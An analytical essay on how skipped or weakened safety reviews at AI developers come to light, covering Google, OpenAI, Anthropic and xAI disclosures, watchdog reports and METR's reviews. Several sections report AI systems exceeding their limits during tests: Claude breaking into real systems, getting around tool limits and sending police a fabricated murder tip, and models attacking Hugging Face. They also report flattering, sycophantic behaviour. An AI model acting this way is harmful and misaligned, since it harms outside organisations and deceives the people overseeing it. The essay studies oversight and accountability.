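Outsiders can also compare a company's public promises with the documents it publishes, without an insider's help. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three promises that the omission appeared to break. Google had made them at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what role outsiders such as governments played in assessing them.

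Tulsee Doshi, who heads the Gemini product, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run the safety tests and would publish a model card at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that days earlier Google had given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. That release was much larger than Microsoft's test in India.

Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, in which it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

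Four months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and say when they did their work.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute, as part of their development. It then told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, so the institute's tests can't have informed the decision to release the model. Google had not answered in April when Fortune asked whether any government had tested the model, so the letter and the questions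 around it led Google to disclose something new.

It is less certain whether Google broke its word. The parts of the Seoul pledge that the two magazines quote set no deadline, and Google did eventually report. Reporting after millions of people have started using the model seems to defeat the pledge's purpose, even if it doesn't violate the quoted wording. The delay is also weak evidence of a bypass, because Google could have reviewed the model properly and been slow to write it up.

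The method was fast, though. Reporters noticed the missing card within about two weeks, while the missing approval in India took 18 months to become public. The method also works on companies whose former staff have not spoken out. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 and that OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool was 22 days late. Campaigners still choose which companies to target. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said the group picked Google because DeepMind is based in London.

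### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, a summary on its website, that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected within days that some of those safeguards were missing.

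Nolan (2026) explained the objection in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. At this level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Breaking such a promise could now also violate SB 53.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In a note near the end of the full *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to a spokesperson, tests and expert judgments, including those of the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that this model lacked this autonomy.

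OpenAI admitted in the same card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. The outside evidence it published could reasonably be read either way. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours of work.

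The timing also looks bad, because OpenAI announced its reading of the rule in the document that accompanied the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's own checks, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought so too. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of the model's internal use would not have been adequate for a formal report on those safeguards. If the Midas Project reads the rule correctly, OpenAI probably broke it.

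Even so, this would be a breach of the framework rather than a bypass of the Safety Advisory Group, because the group took part and agreed with the company. The public learned of the dispute within five days of the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more breaches (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any. OpenAI said again that it was confident in its compliance, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

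The public system cards omit the tiers, but people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the company assigned them privately or never did the assessment. Only the second possibility would suggest that it skipped a review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. When the state sued OpenAI in November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the company had failed to follow its own internal policies. But its first page cited laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

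### What the documents can't settle

In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a coding model. Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that Jimmy Ba misrepresented a model to avoid a test required by EU law, apparently in this same release. An outsider could find the broken threshold by comparing the rule with the score, but only an insider could have alleged the misrepresentation.

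Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material gain in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been using the new model all along. The inference is plausible, but the group could observe only the model's behavior, as Deepa Gupta had with Sydney.

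A company can also avoid breaking its commitments by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thin Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

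### The OpenAI Report Card

In October 2026, a year after OpenAI's agreement with the two attorneys general, a watchdog group graded the company's conduct in the *OpenAI Report Card*. The *Report Card* cites the group's own May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The group is probably the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, whose letter Economic Security Project announced.

The authors conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The evidence is fairly solid. The foundation has 11 directors, and all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board. The agreement required a second nonprofit-only director within a year. The authors suspect that Christiano's appointment was a publicity move, which may be right, but he joined about six weeks before the deadline.

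They also cite evidence from the Musk case about conflicts of interest. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held shares. That is a good reason to want more independent directors, though it concerns money rather than safety reviews.

The safety verdict is harsher and less careful. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dismantling safety teams "since" the restructuring. The four teams are Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, but OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, before the restructuring. The longer explanation correctly spreads the closures over about two years, so the error is only in the summary, which is the part most people will read. The assessment also notes that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team right before its models attacked Hugging Face. This is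 worrying, but the timing alone doesn't show that the team would have prevented the attack.

The authors base their doubts about the Safety and Security Committee's resources on the work of another watchdog, Not For Private Gain. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) appeared within weeks of the deal, so its claims about how the committee would work were predictions. It also called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal.

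Unlike a report card on one company, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lets readers compare several. It credits OpenAI with strong external testing and urges Anthropic to restore its commitments on pausing. Not For Private Gain acknowledged in its September 2026 update that much of the information relevant to the foundation's oversight of OpenAI is not public.

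## Companies' own reports and invited reviewers

Watchdog groups lack the companies' internal records, but the companies sometimes publish some of what is in them. The best example is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where OpenAI admitted that it had released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had doubts. Anthropic has reported at length on what its models did wrong and has let outside reviewers read nonpublic documents.

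### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

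The likely cause was a change in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers during training and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones that score well. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

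Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests of the model's skills and personality. Experts on its staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which mostly check for misuse by malicious users, can block a launch. Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at how they rate and use it.

The April update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. None of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

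OpenAI wrote only that "we decided" and didn't name the person or committee that made the choice. It also didn't say how many testers had doubts or whether any of them wanted a delay.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The restoration was complete about five days after the rollout began, and the public learned of the testers' doubts three days after that.

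This was a mild bypass at most. The testers had a stated role in the review, and OpenAI launched despite what they had noticed. But they had described the model as "slightly off" without advising against the launch, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The rest of the review had favoured the update, so a manager could have said in good faith that it had passed. OpenAI also broke no known rule, because it mostly used its tests of how models misbehave to track progress rather than block launches.

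*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the testers had been told to focus on tone and style. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, which could have been their own judgment. The first account would look worse for the managers, because it suggests they steered the testers away from the problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

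The commitment on testers' impressions matters most here. Someone at OpenAI who launched despite similar doubts today would find it much harder to call that normal procedure. But the company didn't say how strong the doubts must be or who weighs them, so it could still make the same decision.

### Why OpenAI disclosed it

OpenAI had to explain the flattery because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and many of them had noticed it. It didn't have to mention the testers, because users couldn't see their "vibe checks". Deepa Gupta similarly couldn't see whether the DSB had approved Sydney.

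OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was shorter. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer one, which he compared to a good outage postmortem. Engineers write postmortems so that others can learn from a system's failure, and they often avoid blaming individuals. That might explain why OpenAI described the decision in such detail but didn't say who made it.

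The admission also carried fairly little risk for OpenAI. It had already withdrawn the update, and its mistake, trusting users' ratings over a vague feeling, was easy to sympathise with. The testers might have made the story public anyway, as unnamed insiders had done with the shortened tests before GPT-4o's first release. These are guesses about motive, and a sincere wish to be open would fit the facts just as well.

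The testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update would probably have stayed private if users had liked it. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it didn't say whether testers had doubts about any of the others.

### Claude on other people's websites

Anthropic published a series of reports in 2026 on Claude's behaviour during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. In the first report, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems.

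In August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in, from January, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the independent evaluator. It was in a set of tests that the search had left out. Inviting METR had therefore helped to uncover an incident before METR read the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

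Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers cases that the company considers much less severe. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved, but it didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

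Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved murder. It wrote in the Philadelphia police's tip form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page had no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

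The tip was marked as spam, so it didn't lead detectives to investigate anyone. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, and the public heard almost immediately afterwards.

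The October report discloses failures by a model and by the people and software that were supposed to be watching it, but gives much less information about decisions. All four categories describe something Claude did. Bot Mutiny's detailed account mentions nobody who had to approve the test, objected to it or was overruled, and it shows no sign of a bypass.

By the end of July, Anthropic knew that Claude had broken into real systems during tests. In October it said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. In the meantime, someone had apparently decided to keep that access on for some evaluations. It would be useful to know who decided, whether a reviewer had to agree, and whether anyone argued for turning it off sooner. OpenAI at least partly answered similar questions about GPT-4o when it disclosed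 its testers' doubts.

### What prompts a company to report

The table shows how long four self-reported events took to become public and what happened before the company reported them.

| Event | When it happened | When the company reported it | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | April 2025 | May 2025 | Users complained |
| Claude breaks into a real system (the fourth case) | January 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR |
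| Google's Gemini guesses its way into three companies' websites | May 2026 | September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal approached Google |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | July 2026 | October 2026 | Anthropic found the tip in September |

Companies can report a problem very quickly once they know about it and want to discuss it. Their reports can also be more precise than any outsider's, since no journalist could have searched 481 million transcripts. But the Gemini incident, which Bot Mutiny mentions in a summary of The Verge's reporting, shows that a company can keep quiet until someone asks. Google said the model stopped each time, and the company evidently didn't think the episode required an announcement.

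A company that reports its own incident also chooses how to describe it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode. One is that Anthropic told Congress in a letter to blame Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration and not to see them as "evidence of misaligned goals". A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, which explains how Claude could reach other people's systems but not why it attacked them. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

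An outside tester that publishes its own findings depends less on the company's wording and timing. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed eleven weeks later. Although the institute was partly reporting on itself, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, its report meant that the public didn't have to wait for Anthropic to disclose the incident.

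### METR and the private risk report

Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on how much risk its models pose. The August 2026 report has two versions, and the public can read only the redacted one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the review of models before internal deployment and another with Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

The report also discloses some unflattering incidents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. This could have been an accident, but if Anthropic's rules required monitoring and someone chose to run the agents without it, the incident would be closer to a bypass than anything in the October report on websites.

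METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's report about misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version. So they had a better document than the public did, but they didn't check it against the company's records. If Anthropic had left a skipped review out of the internal report, they would have had little chance of noticing.

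Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

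The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review reveals only that the withheld examples make the monitoring look worse, so outsiders can't tell whether they involve a few missed alerts or something much more serious.

METR could say this only because Anthropic allowed it. The company had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but, to its credit, made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but kept its conclusions. METR had also been critical in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low (METR, 2026).

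### More access and more redactions

In November METR published a much closer review of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

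The terms had changed too. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

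With better access, METR reached a stronger conclusion, but the public could see a smaller share of the evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a good reason to hide a training method, but a competitor could do very little with knowing whether a safety review took place and what the reviewers decided, so it is a poor reason to hide those facts.

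METR's review accompanying the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more closely related to safety rules. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's report sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", although its private central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

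Anthropic also thought privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But the statement left out how close the call was, so an outsider who read only the public version would not have known there was anything to dispute. The public and private versions differed in wording, which is not a bypass, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic ignored a reviewer who said it had crossed the threshold.

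### Can an invited reviewer be a real check?

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Those duties cover most kinds of bypass and go well beyond METR's work on its October review.

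Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges also thinks METR's staff are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of these employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

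The point about authority is hard to answer, because a reviewer who depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid losing it, even if nobody threatens them. The point about social ties is weaker, because METR published criticism of Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October. Friendly reviewers might have been less critical than strangers, but they clearly didn't just approve whatever they received.

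Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so a reviewer's verdict depends heavily on judgment, and the field can't develop standards if the evidence for those judgments is secret. This is convincing about risk estimates, but checking whether a company skipped a required review is much simpler, and a reviewer with the right records could do it without new science. METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 were mostly about the harder question of risk.

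### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline comes from a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. The White House had also told AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). However, an incident report does not have to include who approved a release.

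It isn't yet clear what the auditors will examine. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, the procedures that make sure staff follow the rules, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to hire auditors. The auditors will presumably apply those standards. If the standards cover releases, an auditor could check whether each model had its required review, who approved it and what the board heard about it. But the standards could be limited to something narrower, such as security against hackers.

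The companies will choose their own auditors, as they do for their financial accounts. That can work if the auditor has legal duties and a reputation to lose, but a voluntary accord doesn't create those duties by itself.

It is also unclear whether the public will see the findings. Financial auditors publish a short opinion and keep most of what they found private. An AI auditor who did the same might report that a company's controls were adequate overall without mentioning that one model was released over a reviewer's objection.

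## Which bypasses stay hidden

Until outside auditors report something, the public can only guess at hidden bypasses from the ones already known. The table lists the main cases. The xAI case is only an allegation, and the last case is a possible breach of OpenAI's published rules rather than a bypass of its reviewers.

| Case | Kind of bypass | First channel | Disclosure lag | Best evidence | Company's answer |
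|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Review skipped | Former employee, through the press | At least 18 months | Sworn testimony, and Microsoft's admission that it used GPT-4 | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then reversed itself |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | Approval misreported | Insiders, through a journalist's book | 27 months | Sworn testimony on what Altman told the board | Nothing specific |
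| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Need for review misreported, but the review went ahead | Insiders, through the same book | About 17 months | Kwon's Slack message and Murati's testimony | "Not a big deal" |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Review shortened | Unnamed insiders | 2 months | Confirmation by an OpenAI representative | One week was enough |
| o3, 2025 | Review shortened | Unnamed insiders | None (it came out before the release) | Eight unnamed people, and METR on its own access | A good balance of speed and thoroughness |
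| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' doubts overruled | The company's own report | 8 days | OpenAI's admission | "The wrong call" |
| Grok Code 1, 2025 | False account given to avoid a test (alleged) | Former engineer's lawsuit | 10 months | Unsworn complaint | No immediate response |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Safeguards left out, with the reviewers' agreement | Watchdog group | 5 days | OpenAI's own documents | The rule was ambiguous |

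Unnamed insiders quickly revealed both of the shortened reviews, probably because many people take part in testing a model and notice when they have too little time. Misreported approvals took much longer to come out because few people knew both what Altman had said and what the reviewers had decided.

The watchdog group found a conflict between two public documents, and a watchdog can find little else on its own. The only overruled doubts in the table became public because OpenAI chose to mention them. None of these cases was first revealed by legislators' letters or by Musk v. OpenAI, although the lawsuit greatly improved the evidence for three of them.

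Eight cases are too few to support firm rules about disclosure channels. The disclosure lags are also misleading, because the table includes only bypasses that have already become public. If an executive misreported an approval in late 2025 and the story takes as long to come out as the one about the enhancements did, the public will hear of it in early 2028.

### Four conditions for disclosure

A bypass usually becomes public only if four conditions hold. A written rule has to require the review, because otherwise nobody can show that it was skipped. At least one witness has to know about both the rule and the breach. That witness needs the freedom and a motive to speak. Finally, an outlet such as a newspaper, court or regulator has to be willing to take up the story.

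In the India case, Deepa Gupta saw the chatbot but didn't know the rule. Kokotajlo knew about both, had refused to sign the exit agreement, and found an interested newspaper. If any of these had been different, the test might still look like an ordinary product trial.

Without a written rule, a developer can class a new model as a minor update that needs no review. The reviewers then receive no paperwork that would alert them to the missing review. This might have happened with GPT-4 Turbo if Murati had not checked what Altman told her. Wrong classifications are hard to spot because many updates really are minor, and reviewing them all would waste the reviewers' time.

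A company can also change the threshold. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores at least 50 percent on a test, and a new model scores 55. If managers decide that the cut-off should have been 60, the model no longer needs extra safeguards. Outsiders can spot the change if the threshold is in a published framework, but not if only staff know it. OpenAI didn't give senators the DSB's threshold, for example, so that threshold could change without anyone outside noticing.

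A bypass can stay hidden when no outside witness knows enough to report it. For example, a chief executive can tell a manager in a corridor to go ahead without waiting for the committee. Only those two people know, and if they later disagree about what was said, there is no document to settle it. Even in the GPT-4 Turbo episode, the best evidence is a message about a conversation, not a record of it.

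Outsiders also have trouble detecting when a company uses a model internally before release. A developer can use a new model to write its code for weeks before the public hears of it. During that time, no customer can complain about the model, and the developer hasn't yet published a system card. Hundreds of employees may use it, but very few will know which review it needed first. Some companies publish a little about this stage, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's models also attracted attention by breaking into Hugging Face during testing, but outsiders would have no such incident to notice if a model went into use without its internal review and then behaved well.

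Some bypasses stay hidden because the people who know about them aren't free to speak. Lawyers are the most restricted. If a company's lawyers advise that a release doesn't need a review, they generally can't tell a reporter, and privilege protects the advice in court. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so someone suing the company could still ask whether the review took place. But the reasons for skipping it, which would show whether the company had made an honest mistake, would probably stay secret.

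Sometimes the reviewers meet, but they get only two days and a summary written by the product team, and they approve the model knowing that management will launch it regardless. An insider who objects has no broken rule or false statement to show a reporter, nor even a concrete detail like the launch party invitation in the story about GPT-4o's rushed tests. An empty review of this kind may well be the most common of the six bypasses, because it is the easiest for managers and lets them say truthfully that the model passed.

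### xAI and the disappearing messages

Even a witness who is willing to talk may have no documents left. In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple's use of ChatGPT in its devices harmed competition. In a brief filed in the case the following February, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of the "systematic and intentional destruction" of relevant documents.

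OpenAI's main evidence was a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. He and Musk discussed business only on Signal and XChat, a similar service from X, and Musk set the messages to disappear within a week. More sensitive messages disappeared sooner. He didn't recall anyone telling him to keep documents for the lawsuit against OpenAI that was already under way.

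The declaration is a first-hand account of what he saw and was told to do. His claim that Musk wanted to make sure the messages weren't preserved is an inference from their dealings. He also now works for OpenAI, which is a good reason for caution.

xAI's answer was thin, at least as OpenAI described it. Asked to admit that its executives had used such tools for relevant messages, xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant. It later denied the claim on the ground that it wasn't currently aware of any such messages. But nobody can find a message that has deleted itself, and OpenAI complained that xAI gave no sign of having asked its executives whether they had sent any.

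The companies were still arguing about documents in May. OpenAI complained that it had received 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and nothing from Signal or XChat, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). X replied that Musk was not a plaintiff and that "no one" was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). That reply concerned Musk's emails, not the deleted messages. 9to5Mac reported that Judge Mark Pittman rejected xAI's attempt to keep Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails out of the case.

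It isn't clear how the court ruled on the accusation of destroying evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that the lawsuit continued against OpenAI after xAI dropped its claims against Apple in September.

Two earlier court findings that OpenAI quoted make the accusation more believable. In 2022 a Delaware court concluded that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. In September 2025 the court in Musk v. OpenAI found that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages Musk handed over. However, companies suing each other have a strong incentive to make this kind of accusation. Apple has also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, in a separate trade secrets lawsuit, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026).

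None of this shows that xAI destroyed evidence about a safety review. The former finance chief described messages about strategy, finances and how Grok compared with its rivals, and he left the month before Jimmy Ba allegedly misrepresented Grok Code 1 in August 2025. But if xAI's leaders discussed that dispute in the same way, their messages were gone long before Devin Kim sued in June 2026. Kwon's Slack message about GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, was still available to reporters more than two years later.

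Disappearing messages can have innocent uses, such as limiting what a hacker could steal. Critics of a chief executive use them too, as Sutskever did when he sent his memo to the directors.

A court also won't order a company to hand over documents just because they would interest the public. In the same antitrust case, the court refused xAI's request for documents from Jan Leike because they did not "appear to be relevant or proportional to the needs of the case", AppleInsider reported. That was probably the right decision in a dispute about Apple's phones, but the documents could be very informative about safety.

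### Why so many cases involve OpenAI

Seven of the eight cases in the table involve OpenAI. OpenAI may have bypassed more reviews than its competitors, but the four conditions have also been easier to meet there.

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and when it did, both sides had a reason to tell reporters their version. Directors who depended on the chief executive's goodwill or owned a lot of stock might have handled the same false report privately.

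Few people with a grievance against an AI company can afford a lawsuit as long as Musk's, and fewer have old emails with its founders. OpenAI also has many former employees who talk publicly about safety, and it shared the DSB with Microsoft, so people at both companies could know that a rule existed.

Few of these conditions hold elsewhere. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company and has had no comparable public break between its leaders and a board. Concerns about its models in 2025 and 2026 came mainly from comparing public documents. The record on xAI consists mostly of one lawsuit and a mismatch between a published rule and a test score. None of the cases above involves a Chinese developer, but the channels that exposed them were largely American. Chinese courts don't offer American-style discovery, and members of the US Congress have little influence over Chinese companies.

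The absence of publicly known bypasses can be weak evidence that a company had none, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two companies each bypass six reviews, and each bypass becomes public independently of the others. At the first company, each bypass has a 50 percent chance of becoming public, so three will on average, and the chance that none does is under 2 percent. At the second, each has a 5 percent chance, so the chance that none becomes public is about 74 percent (0.95 to the sixth power), and the company will probably appear to have bypassed no reviews even though it bypassed as many as the first.

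The lack of known cases is some evidence against frequent, flagrant bypasses, but weaker evidence against a few quiet ones. If Google had openly ignored its reviewers for years, hundreds of people would probably have known, and one of them might well have talked.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Economists have better data on a similar problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous, for instance because a court had dismissed them or the company had settled for under $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the fraud.

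The companies themselves had revealed some of the frauds, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. No single group revealed most of the other 152. Employees revealed 17 percent and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5 percent. Journalists and industry regulators each revealed 13 percent, and auditors 10.5 percent. The SEC revealed only 7 percent and law firms 3 percent.

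When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the share found by journalists rose to 24 percent. A reporter gains more from exposing a famous company than an obscure one. This is another reason to expect more stories about OpenAI than about a small developer with the same practices.

Money made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under US law, people who expose fraud against the government receive between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Someone who reports a skipped safety review usually gets no such reward, and may lose equity.

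Legal protection seems to have done much less. The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had any effect. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. California's whistleblower rules for AI could work better, but these findings are a reason not to expect too much of them.

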